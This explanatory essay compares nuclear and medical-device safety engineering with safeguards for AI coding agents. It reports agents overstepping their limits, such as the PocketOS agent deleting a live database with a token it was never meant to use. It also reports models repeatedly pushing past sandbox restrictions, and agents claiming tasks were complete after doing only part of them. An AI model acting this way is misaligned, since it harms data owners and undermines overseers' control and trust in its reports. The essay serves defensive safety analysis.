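Both systems can shut the reactor down automatically. According to Betts and Welbourne (1992), in *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*, each has four channels and acts when two of them detect a reading outside its limits. One broken channel therefore can't prevent a shutdown or cause one. A system would miss a real emergency only if at least three channels failed. If each channel failed independently in one emergency in 100, the system would miss about four emergencies in a million.

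If all four channels run identical software that mishandles one emergency in 10,000, they will make the same error because they receive much the same readings, so voting cannot correct it. The whole system will fail about once in 10,000 emergencies, and adding more channels would not help. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell \`B´ reactor protection system*, confirm that common-cause failures, rather than random breakdowns, limited the reliability claimed for both systems.

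### What two different systems can achieve

Engineers describe a protection system by its probability of failure on demand, the share of emergencies in which it does not respond. This is the miss rate m in the formula for expected harm. In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a study group set up to advise Britain's nuclear safety authorities put the lowest failure rate that should be claimed for software at one in 10,000 demands. Sizewell B required less of its computerised primary system, which was allowed one failure in 1,000 demands. Its hard-wired secondary system was allowed one in 10,000.

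Such failure rates are low enough to be useful, and a team can still verify them by testing. It needs about 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure to support a claim of one in 1,000 with 99% confidence. At Sizewell B each test took about five minutes, so that many tests would take 16 days. Supporting a claim of one in ten million for a single system would take about 440 years.

If the two systems fail independently, however, the chance that both fail in the same emergency is

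1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

Neither system could support this figure on its own. More generally, the IAEA says that with several independent levels, each component needs only moderate reliability, which engineers can observe in practice. With fewer levels, or levels that depend on each other, each component must meet a stricter target that is harder to check.

A shared cause can remove most of the benefit. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that the two systems fail for separate reasons, and c the chance that one cause defeats both. When all three are small, the chance that both fail is about

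c + q₁ × q₂

| Primary fails, separate cause | Secondary fails, separate cause | Shared cause | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Never | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

If a shared cause makes both systems fail once in 100,000 emergencies, the pair is about 100 times less reliable. Making each system ten times more reliable then barely helps, as the last row shows. The shared cause could be a wrong assumption about which readings signal danger, which people built into both systems because they worked from the same analysis.

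It is also hard to prove that two systems will fail independently, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed for separately written programs. Littlewood and colleagues call claims of extremely high reliability unbelievable when they depend on two different programs failing independently. They are more willing to trust a very simple backup, possibly hard-wired, because engineers can plausibly argue that it is free of some kinds of design fault. Nobody could argue this convincingly about a program as large as Sizewell B's primary system, which had about 100,000 lines of code.

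Software is still expensive to approve under this approach. Littlewood and colleagues report that approval has recently been very expensive in Britain, given the rather modest reliability that regulators accepted. The primary system must also meet the regulator's standards even when it has a backup. In its assessment of the UK HPR1000, a later reactor design, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) found that a secondary system based on hardware provided adequate diversity, but the applicant still had to correct significant shortfalls in how the software-based platform for the most important safety functions had been produced. For another design, the EPR, the companies addressed ONR's concerns partly by claiming lower reliability for the computers and adding a system that didn't use computers.

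### When American regulators require a diverse backup

*Branch Technical Position 7-19* (Revision 9, 2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) guidance for staff who review digital systems, warns that hidden design faults can survive normal testing and disable all the redundant parts of a system at once. This can happen because the parts have identical software or requirements, or because they are connected in ways nobody noticed.

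The revision follows a change of policy in May 2023, when the Commission allowed applicants to use estimates of risk to justify their designs, in some cases without a diverse automatic backup. The policy now has four points:

1. The applicant assesses whether the plant has enough defence in depth and diversity, in as much detail as the risk of the digital system warrants.
2. It analyses each possible common-cause failure using realistic assumptions, estimates of risk, or both.
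3. It shows that the failure can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or that it adds no significant risk. If it cannot show this, it must provide a diverse means of protection.
4. It provides displays and manual controls in the main control room that the same failure is unlikely to disable, or proposes another approach that is equally safe.

This gives applicants more freedom to rely on good design, but they have to show that the design is good enough. If they cannot, they still need a diverse backup. According to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), regulators in other countries also agree that protection against common-cause failure is necessary, though they accept different ways of demonstrating it.

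An applicant can avoid further analysis of a common-cause failure by testing alone, but only if the system is very simple. The tests have to cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system with 50 sensors, each giving one of 100 readings, has 100⁵⁰ possible inputs. At one test per second, trying them all would take more than 10⁹² years. Testing a language model this way would take far longer, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

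The diverse backup can be ordinary equipment or a person, if it is good enough to do the job in time and unlikely to fail for the same reason. If an applicant relies on diversity within the digital system, each part must be able to perform the safety function alone, and the parts must not share a power supply, memory or engineering tool whose failure could disable the function. The NRC mentions a simpler option, a timer that works independently of the software and puts equipment into a safe state if the software stops responding.

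The review must also consider actions that nobody requested. If an emergency cooling system starts only partly but reports success, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if it had not started at all. Coding agents cause the same problem when they report a task as complete after doing only part of it or doing something else.

### What regulators have said about AI

In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which sets out principles rather than binding rules. The paper starts from existing safety engineering and calls for more scrutiny of AI systems that have more autonomy or whose failure would have worse consequences. A program that sorts maintenance reports for an engineer would need much less evidence than one that adjusts a reactor's power by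 itself.

The broader American rules for digital safety systems are changing too. An executive order of May 2025 requires the NRC to overhaul its regulations and guidance. In December 2025, the NRC (2025) proposed adopting the 2018 edition of the main engineering standard for reactor safety systems. In March 2026, it released two draft volumes of *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2026). The 2024 guidance may therefore not last long.

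Under that guidance, a language model could hardly serve as a reactor's only means of automatic shutdown. Its developer could not test every input and would struggle to show by other means that a common-cause failure was unlikely. The developer would probably have to add a simple backup, and most of the reliability it could prove would come from that backup.

### What extra layers can hide

Critics of defence in depth argue that added layers create new dangers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices make a system more complex, so that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described a "fallacy" of defence in depth. In a well-protected plant, one failed safeguard often has no visible effect, so faults can accumulate until an unusual event exposes them all. The psychologist James Reason called such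 faults latent failures, and compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes occasionally line up.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 fits all three descriptions. When the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, backup pumps started, but somebody had left the valves in their pipes closed. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that it had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the flow. About half the core melted.

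The closed valves were a latent failure, because they made no difference until the plant needed the backup pumps. The misleading light shows how a complex plant can confuse its operators, who then cut back a layer of protection that was working. The IAEA lists the accident among those in which mistaken human actions set off common-cause failures.

In the IAEA's account, the industry accepts much of this diagnosis but keeps its layers of protection. Operators have to test safety systems regularly, and having several layers does not justify running a plant without one of them. They also have to find the root causes of incidents that a later layer stopped. The IAEA calls such an incident a precursor if it could have led to an accident under other conditions, and is especially concerned with precursors that could affect more than one layer.

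This reply depends on people looking for the gaps. For a long time, designers analysed accidents at full power more thoroughly than accidents during shutdown, when maintenance may take safety systems out of service. Some later studies found that both states contributed similarly to the risk of core damage. A software team could make the same mistake by guarding its live system carefully and treating work in a test environment as harmless. The PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment when it deleted the live database.

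The accident at Three Mile Island is a good argument for making layers of defence simple, visible and regularly tested, but it gives little reason to have fewer of them. The containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside after the other defences had failed.

For coding agents, the most useful lesson is to record and review what the controls block. If a sandbox stops 50 forbidden actions a week and nobody reads the log, the team will not notice when a new model raises the number to 500. The problem will stay hidden until someone runs the agent without the sandbox. Backups can also have hidden flaws. PocketOS kept some of its backups on the same storage volume as the database, which it could have discovered by trying to restore from a separate copy.

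### Which safeguards of a coding agent are diverse?

Applied to coding agents, the NRC's test for a diverse backup is whether the cause of an agent's error would also make the safeguard fail.

| Safeguard | What it may share with the agent | Diverse? |
|---|---|---|
| More written rules | The model that has to follow them | No |
| A reviewer or classifier from the same model family | Training, and the same ambiguous request | Hardly |
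| A model from another developer | Much of the public training data, and the same request | Partly |
| A person answering approval prompts | The limited information in the prompt | Yes, but often too unreliable |
| An operating-system limit or narrow permission | Settings, if the agent can change them | Yes, if it cannot |
| A backup under separate credentials | Nothing, if the agent has no access | Yes, but only for lost data |

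Suppose a classifier misses 11% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's did in its experiment with planted commands, and a team adds a second classifier with the same miss rate. If the two failed independently, both would miss 1.2% of dangerous actions. If half of each classifier's misses came from shared causes, both would miss about 5.8%, nearly five times as many. If the team instead adds a permission rule that blocks the same actions but is missing in one session out of 100, the combined miss rate is 0.11%, provided those sessions are no harder for the classifier than the rest.

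A second model from the same family can still be a useful check if it receives different evidence, as in the FALCON experiment. But its independence would be hard to quantify, and a regulator would be unlikely to give the check much credit.

Human approval is diverse in that people and models fail for different reasons. But the NRC also requires a backup to be reliable enough for its task, and Anthropic's testers were far less reliable than that. An engineer who has time to investigate while reviewing one planned change to a live database is closer to the manual backup the NRC has in mind.

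An operating-system limit is the best candidate on this list for stopping an action because it does not depend on how any model interprets the request. It is still software, though, and can contain faults. Nuclear engineers would also want to keep it separate from the agent it restrains. British practice separates the systems that run a reactor from those that shut it down, which reduces common-cause failures and lets engineers focus their evidence on the shutdown systems. A coding agent breaks that separation if it can edit its own permission settings or rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. The limit is more independent if an administrator sets it from an account the agent cannot use.

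## How do medical device rules rank safer design, protective measures and warnings?

Makers of medical devices have to reduce risks in an order of preference set by ISO 14971, the International Organization for Standardization's risk management standard for those devices. They first try to design a danger out, then add protection against any that remains, and rely on warnings last. In this order, a permission that a coding agent cannot change clearly ranks above an instruction it may ignore, but a more reliable model is harder to place.

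### Three kinds of risk control

BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body, describes the options in order:

- Inherently safe design and manufacture ensures that a hazardous situation cannot occur. For example, designers can make a single-use device impossible to reuse, or put high-voltage parts where nobody can touch them.
- Protective measures make a hazardous situation or the resulting harm less likely, or the harm less severe. Examples are covers against electric shock, lead screens against radiation, and alarms.
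- Information for safety tells users what to do or avoid, through warnings, instructions and training.

Manufacturers must verify that each control is in place, that it works and that it has not created a new risk. If the remaining risk is too high and further controls are impracticable, they may weigh that risk against the medical benefit. If the benefit is too small, they must change the device, restrict its use or abandon it. European law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, so they should combine safer design, protective measures and warnings, according to BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019).

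Medical Device HQ's *What is new in ISO 14971:2019* explains that the current edition names manufacture as well as design because many people had thought the preferred option covered only design. The same distinction applies to coding agents, which can do harm while making a product as well as through the code they write.

| Type of control | Against harmful actions | Against faulty code |
|---|---|---|
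| Inherently safe design | No access to the live database; a tool with no delete function | Languages and libraries that rule out a kind of flaw |
| Protective measures | Sandboxes, action classifiers, undo periods | Tests, scanners, code review |
| Information for safety | Written rules; in practice, approval prompts | Security guidelines, requests for secure code |

Withholding access removes the hazard only if the agent cannot get that access another way. PocketOS never meant to give its agent the token it used to delete the database, but had left the token in a file the agent could read. A sandbox counts as a protective measure because the dangerous access still exists behind it, and the protection is lost if somebody removes the sandbox or forgets to set it up.

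Approval prompts are harder to classify because they resemble both protective measures and warnings. A prompt blocks the command until somebody answers, and ISO 14971 counts alarms as protective measures. Unlike an alarm, which sounds when something is wrong, a prompt appears for harmless and dangerous commands alike. It protects only users who read it carefully, as a warning label does, and Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts.

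Information for safety can still help. In Wu and colleagues' test, adding one sentence asking for secure code nearly doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of secure solutions, though more than half of its solutions still failed.

### Is a more reliable model a safer design?

Inherently safe design means that the hazardous situation cannot occur. A better model only makes that situation less likely, though a developer could argue that it is a safer design in the ordinary sense, because it improves the agent itself and adds nothing around it. If a new model reduced the rate of harmful actions in the hypothetical team from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the team would expect two a year instead of 20, and either one could delete the live database.

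ISO 14971 expects a protective measure to make harm less likely, so a more reliable model fits better in that category. The team would also have to verify the improvement, which by the rule of three would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Checking that a credential cannot delete anything, by contrast, takes minutes.

Taking an ability away from an agent can make it inherently safe in a way that improving its reliability does not. If an agent's only access to a database is a tool that adds records, the agent cannot delete any, however badly its model reasons.

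The order sets what designers should try first, but it doesn't measure how well each option works. In Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection test, switching to a more resistant model would have prevented far more attacks than adding an automated reviewer did. If both count as protective measures, ISO 14971 doesn't rank the reviewer higher just for being outside the model.

Better models are also more important for faulty code, because permissions can't stop an agent from writing a wrong pricing rule. Inherently safe design can still prevent some flaws. For example, a database library that always keeps commands separate from data prevents SQL injection wherever a person or model uses it properly.

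### Classifying software as if it will fail

A second standard, IEC 62304 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers how manufacturers develop and maintain device software. It has three safety classes, which the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, defines in simplified form:

| Class | Worst harm the software could contribute to |
|---|---|
| A | No injury |
| B | Injury, but not serious |
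| C | Death or serious injury |

The class determines how much documentation, development work and testing the standard requires. Software that the manufacturer has not classified belongs in class C.

The decision tree in LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* also starts from class C. The manufacturer asks whether a software failure could create a hazardous situation. If so, it evaluates the risk controls outside the software and asks whether the risk would still be unacceptable. It considers how serious the injury could be only after that.

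For this purpose, the manufacturer must treat the probability of a software failure as 1, even though no one expects the software to fail every time. The rule prevents a manufacturer from choosing a lower class based on a failure rate it cannot demonstrate.

This amounts to setting p to 1 in the formula for expected harm, so the result depends on m and D. A more reliable model would not lower an agent's class. An action classifier outside the agent could, but only if it were effective enough. If the agent is certain to attempt something dangerous and the classifier misses 11% of such commands, there is an 11% chance of harm. A team might accept that risk if the worst outcome is losing an afternoon's work, but not if a patient could die.

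Software quality still matters because class C software must meet the strictest development requirements. A manufacturer can reduce that work by putting an effective safeguard outside the software, but not by claiming that the software is good.

### An infusion pump with and without a hardware limit

Suppose a pump gives a patient a strong painkiller at 2 millilitres an hour from a 50-millilitre bag. The motor can deliver up to 1,000 millilitres an hour. If a software failure runs it at full speed, the bag will be empty in three minutes and the overdose could kill the patient, so the software is in class C.

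The manufacturer now adds an electrical circuit that measures the motor's speed with its own sensor and cuts the power above 5 millilitres an hour, whatever the software commands. If the software fails, the patient can then receive at most two and a half times the prescribed rate. If doctors conclude that this could make the patient ill but not seriously injure them, the software moves to class B.

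That conclusion depends on how long the failure lasts. In an eight-hour night, the patient could receive 40 millilitres instead of 16. A second circuit could stop the pump after 20 millilitres in eight hours, which would limit the excess to 4 millilitres. If that excess is harmless and the software can cause no other unacceptable risk, the software could be in class A. MedDeviceGuide's *IEC 62304 Medical Device Software Lifecycle* gives a similar example where a current limiter on a surgical motor could lower the software from class C to B or A.

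The circuits justify a lower class only if they are independent of the software. If the limiter gets its speed reading from the pump's program, one fault can defeat both. The same is true if the program sets the limit, and designers may be tempted to allow this because other treatments need much higher rates. If a pump is used for many drugs, somebody therefore has to set the limit separately for each one, and that person can make a mistake. Teams have a similar problem when an agent's sandbox needs different exceptions for each project.

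These circuits also protect only against an overdose. If the pump delivers a drug that maintains the patient's blood pressure, a software failure that stops the motor could be fatal. The software would then stay in class C unless another independent safeguard dealt with that failure. Similarly, a coding agent without permission to delete data could still break the backup program.

The edition in force in October 2026 is still the 2006 standard with its first amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015). Johner (2026) notes in *IEC 62304 2nd Edition* that people increasingly doubt that a text older than the iPhone reflects current practice. The committee received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and has decided to issue a second draft, so the Johner Institute thinks the new edition may not appear until 2029.

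The draft would replace the three classes with two levels. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), level I corresponds roughly to class A, and level II to classes B and C. If the final edition keeps this change, a hardware limit that moves a pump's software from C to B would no longer reduce the required work, but one that moves it to A still would. The draft's guidance on AI adds no mandatory requirements, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026).

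### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine for cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known cases between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

The earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 were based on models that had worked without a computer. The computer made them more convenient, but they kept their hardware interlocks, which prevent a machine from operating in a dangerous state. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. The company decided not to duplicate all the old interlocks and relied on software checks for much of the protection.

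The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger, because equipment on a turntable converted the beam into X-rays and absorbed much of its energy. If the strong beam ran without this equipment in place, it could hit the patient almost directly. A typical dose was about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A hospital physicist estimated that the first known victim had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads.

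In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, the operator entered the type of treatment and then corrected it within about eight seconds, while the software was still setting the machine's magnets. One part of the program did not register the correction but another did, so the turntable moved to its new position while the beam kept its old settings.

The Therac-20 had the same software error. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that his machine blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students started using it. After the Tyler accidents, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the error. The Therac-20's protective circuits had stopped the beam from turning on, so the error had injured nobody.

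The Therac case is better evidence for external controls than most accidents because the same software error occurred in the Therac-20, which had interlocks, and the Therac-25, which did not. Under IEC 62304, the faulty routine would have been class C software in the Therac-25 but could have been in a lower class in the Therac-20. Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that software is safe or unsafe only as part of the system around it. Likewise, the same coding agent can be fairly harmless with a test database and dangerous with an account-wide token.

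Nobody had understood that the blown fuses were also a warning. The interlocks stopped the fault from hurting anyone, but they did not show staff that the software had caused it.

### Reliability, warnings and the next bug

AECL based its confidence in the Therac-25 partly on numerical estimates of risk. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, redesigned how the machine detected the turntable's position, and claimed the new design was at least 100,000 times safer. But its engineers had been unable to reproduce the fault, and Leveson and Turner think software was the more likely cause.

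That November, Canadian regulators asked AECL for an independent interlock on the turntable. AECL did not install one at the time, and four more overdoses followed. Such an interlock might not have prevented all four, because in Tyler the turntable responded to the operator's correction but the beam settings were wrong.

A good record in use did not protect patients either. *The Therac-25 Incidents* describes the software as highly reliable because it had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. Such a record can show that overdoses are rare, but not how severe the first one will be.

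Warnings on the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine were frequent, unclear and easy to dismiss, a pattern that users of coding agents may recognise. One clinic averaged 40 malfunctions on some days. The machine reported many faults only as numbers, which the operator's manual did not explain, and operators could often continue by pressing one key. In Hamilton, the operator restarted the treatment four times because the display showed that no dose had been delivered. A technician from AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. One operator testified that her training had left her believing an overdose was virtually impossible because the machine had so many safety mechanisms.

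In this case even a careful operator had little chance of noticing the danger. The instruments that measured the dose could not handle such a strong beam and showed a low reading. A control can thus fail because of the danger it is meant to detect. A monitoring program that an agent can switch off, or that runs on a server the agent can delete, has the same weakness.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on one bug. In January 1987, after AECL had found the error behind the Tyler accidents, a different software error caused another overdose in Yakima, Washington. They conclude that "there will always be another bug". They also blame AECL's poor follow-up of accident reports, weak software engineering and unrealistic risk estimates. Restoring the interlocks alone would not have fixed these problems.

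AECL's final repair plan corrected the known software errors, made more than 20 other changes to the software, and added a hardware circuit that shut the beam off after a single excessive pulse. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that nobody could be certain all the dangerous software faults were gone, but he was confident that the new hardware and software protections would prevent a catastrophe.

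Three decades later, Leveson found that software was still often replacing interlocks in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants. She also writes that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, not coding errors. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened after she wrote this, fit that pattern. Agents that make fewer coding errors would therefore not address the main cause of such accidents unless they also noticed dangerous requirements.

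### Changes the FDA approves in advance

After such a repair, a machine's software may stay the same for years. A manufacturer of an AI device may want to retrain its model much more often, and some changes would normally need a new application to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer use its original application to get approval for certain future changes. The FDA first published final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) reports. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

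According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer uses the plan to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures in X-ray images might plan to retrain it for new scanners. The maker could set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate, and keep the old version if the new one fails either test. It would not need a new application for each change the plan covers, but Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, point out that some changes still require one.

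A software team can use the same idea for model updates by deciding, before a new model arrives, which tests it must pass and how much worse it may do on each. The choice of tests matters because a team that looked only at OpenAI's combined score for finishing a task and overwriting nothing would have accepted GPT-5.6 Sol as equal to GPT-5.5. With a separate limit on overwrites, the team could have caught the decline.

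Other parts of the FDA's approach do not apply easily to coding agents. A device manufacturer decides how to change its own model, but most teams that use coding agents get a new model from another company and cannot know everything that has changed. A retrained fracture detector also does the same job as before, whereas a new coding model may attempt things its predecessor could not, and a plan written for the old model may include no tests for them.

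Narrow permissions make it easier to switch models. If an agent has no access to the live database, the team only has to check that the update hasn't changed that permission, rather than prove that the new model would leave the database alone.

### Tools that help to make a device

The FDA has separate guidance for software that manufacturers use in production and quality management. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) replaced a version from the previous September and explicitly includes AI tools. The guidance is not legally binding, but manufacturers are legally required to validate such software. Under the guidance, a manufacturer should examine each function of a tool, identify reasonably foreseeable failures, even unlikely ones, and do more checking where a failure could make the device unsafe.

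One of the FDA's examples is a program that automatically orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate, because that person should reject a wrong delivery. If the program also does the checking, the risk is high. In another example, a tool that helps write automated tests is low-risk because it runs in a separate test environment, where its failure would only delay work.

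In both examples, the risk depends on what surrounds the tool. Similarly, aviation may not require a tool to be qualified if people verify its output. A company could classify uses of a coding agent in the same way. An agent that drafts test scripts in a separate environment would need little evidence, while one that changes the temperature of a sterilisation process on its own would need a great deal.

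The materials example assumes that the human check works. Someone comparing a delivered part with a specification knows what to check, but a developer approving an agent's command often has to guess what the command will do. A company should therefore not lower the risk rating just because it has an approval prompt. Under ISO 14971, it would have to show that the check is effective.

Craven (2025) reported in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* that the September version left unanswered some concerns about validating certain kinds of software and tools. The guidance also doesn't cover validating software that is part of a device. The manufacturer has to meet IEC 62304 for the infusion pump's code whether an agent or an engineer writes it. That code might be in class A with both circuits in place and would be in class C without them, whichever model wrote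 it.

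## Do better models make controls less necessary, or more?

The maker of an infusion pump cannot lower its software's safety class by claiming that the software is good. Companies that use coding agents face no such rule, and as models improve, they have more reason to remove checks that now rarely catch anything. AI developers partly agree with removing checks and are replacing approval prompts with automated ones. But they are also spending more on sandboxes and monitoring, because people give better models more work and wider access.

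### When a check costs more than it saves

A check costs something every time it runs, but it helps only when it stops a harmful action. If c is the cost of one check and s is the share of harmful actions it stops, the check is worth having when

p × s × D > c

Suppose the hypothetical team pays its developers $90 an hour and has no other check. Reading a prompt takes 16 seconds and stops 45% of harmful actions, as conventional prompts did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, so each prompt costs $0.40. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and causes $2,000 of damage, a prompt prevents $0.90 of damage on average. With a model that errs a tenth as often, it prevents $0.09 and is no longer worth reading. In practice it would probably prevent even less, because people are less attentive when dangerous requests are rare.

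The answer is different for an action that has one chance in 100,000 of deleting a live database worth $1 million. Reading the prompt for that action prevents $4.50 of damage on average, and the model would have to improve another elevenfold before the prompt cost more than it saved. As models make fewer errors, checks on actions that can do little damage stop being worthwhile long before checks on actions that can do a lot.

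Anthropic argues for fewer human checks on practical grounds when it promotes auto mode. It says auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, and makes it more practical to leave a model working for hours. Team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though the most active teams may also have been the most likely to adopt it. Anthropic's argument is about who should check each action, and it still describes auto mode's classifier as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox.

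People also switch off burdensome controls. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure it for each new capability, while a single setting turns off every approval prompt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers in January 2026 that he had resolved not to give Codex full access to his computer but gave in after two hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*, he did so because the agent seemed to do reasonable things. But he worried that failures may be catastrophic yet so rare that people will drift into trusting agents before anyone has built the necessary security.

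Some companies think people are still too cautious. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar claims. Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 completes half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The estimate is evidence of capability, but it doesn't measure what the model does when it fails. An agent might give up harmlessly, or it might try to finish by using a credential it wasn't authorised to use, which could do serious damage.

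The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects commercial pressure to decide the question whatever the evidence. In this view, companies will remove people who no longer add anything to the process, and a developer that builds its agents to keep people involved will face pressure to compromise.

### Wider access and unexpected routes

Anthropic argued for firmer limits in May 2026. It divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Anthropic writes that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance of failure, but the potential damage grows with every new ability and permission. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. It now grants such access routinely, because refusing would mean leaving idle an agent that can do the work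 of a team.

Anthropic does not think every capable model should have this access. It judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to be released in April 2026. It expects to release models of similar ability more broadly once safeguards have matured and other organisations have strengthened their critical systems.

More capable models also fail in different ways. Weaker models are more likely to misread a situation and make an obvious error. More capable ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody thought to forbid. This weakens any list of forbidden actions, because its author has to foresee each route. Limiting which systems the agent can reach requires less foresight, because it blocks every route that leads outside those systems.

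OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports the same change in the company's own models. Earlier models stopped at a sandbox limit, while a newer model, built to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying and sometimes got past it. Existing tests had missed this behaviour. OpenAI paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It also changed the model, which had become worse at remembering instructions in long sessions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious breach in the following weeks.

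People disagree about whether this way of working can continue. Dean W. Ball of OpenAI expects such problems to matter more as models improve, and recommends careful measurement and monitoring rather than alarm or complacency. thezvi, who quotes him, welcomes the pause but thinks a developer that keeps patching the latest problem is sitting on a "time bomb". OpenAI concedes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it relies on limited release and the ability to withdraw a model. This works if the first serious failure, which a better model only delays, is small enough to learn from. A cap on damage makes that more likely.

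### A tenfold improvement that changes nothing

The hypothetical team expected to lose $8,000 a year with its old model. It now buys a model that errs a tenth as often. Pleased with the results, it lets the agent take ten times as many actions with nobody watching, though the automated checks still run.

| Situation | Actions a year | Harmful actions | Not stopped | Loss from each | Expected loss |
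|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20,000 | 20 | 4 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| New model, same work | 20,000 | 2 | 0.4 | $2,000 | $800 |
| New model, ten times the work | 200,000 | 20 | 4 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| The same, with wider access | 200,000 | 20 | 4 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Wider access, loss capped at $200 | 200,000 | 20 | 4 | $200 | $800 |
| Loss capped, checks removed | 200,000 | 20 | 20 | $200 | $4,000 |

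The extra work cancels the whole improvement. If the team also gives the agent access to more valuable systems, it loses five times as much as it did originally, even though the model is ten times as reliable. Limiting each failure to $200, for example with narrow credentials and backups the agent cannot reach, brings the loss back to $800. The last row supports the case for fewer checks, because with the cap in place the team could remove every check and lose only half as much as it did at the start. Anthropic likewise says that a tight perimeter lets users relax their oversight.

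Someone who favours better models can object that the team is getting ten times as much done. In the third row, the loss per action has fallen from $0.40 to $0.04, which is worthwhile if the work is valuable. This objection is sound for small losses that a company can pay out of its earnings, but weaker for a loss that could close the company. If one harmful action in 20 would delete the live database, the chance of losing it in a given year is about 18% with either the old model or the new one doing ten times the work, and the customers whose records it holds gain nothing from the extra output.

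The cap also has to hold when failures are related. If a mistaken deletion costs $200, an agent that repeats it 50 times would cost the team $10,000. A limit on the total, such as a daily quota of deletions, would guard against this better than a limit on each action.

Real figures for both changes are scarce. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and its study of Claude Code use, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. These numbers measure use, not consequential actions. In OpenAI's April test, GPT-5.5 took severe actions at the same rate as GPT-5.4, so any growth in use between those two versions would have raised the total number of severe actions.

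### What people do as they gain experience

Claude Code users supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to unofficial notes at jc-aiwiki on Anthropic's February 2026 study, that share is above 40% among people who have used it for 750 sessions or more, and the interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* explains that experienced users step in when something seems unusual, instead of approving each action.

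This could mean that people have replaced a tedious form of supervision with a better one, since they spend less time on harmless requests and can look at where the work is heading. But interrupting an agent protects only against harm that takes time. The agent works for a median of about 45 seconds between user messages, while the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even an attentive developer would probably have noticed it too late. The interruption rate also does not measure how many harmful actions people caught, because someone may stop an agent for choosing an ugly design.

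Anthropic is doubtful too. Watching for drift requires an attentive, technically skilled user, and it becomes harder as agents write more ambitious commands and when several agents work at once.
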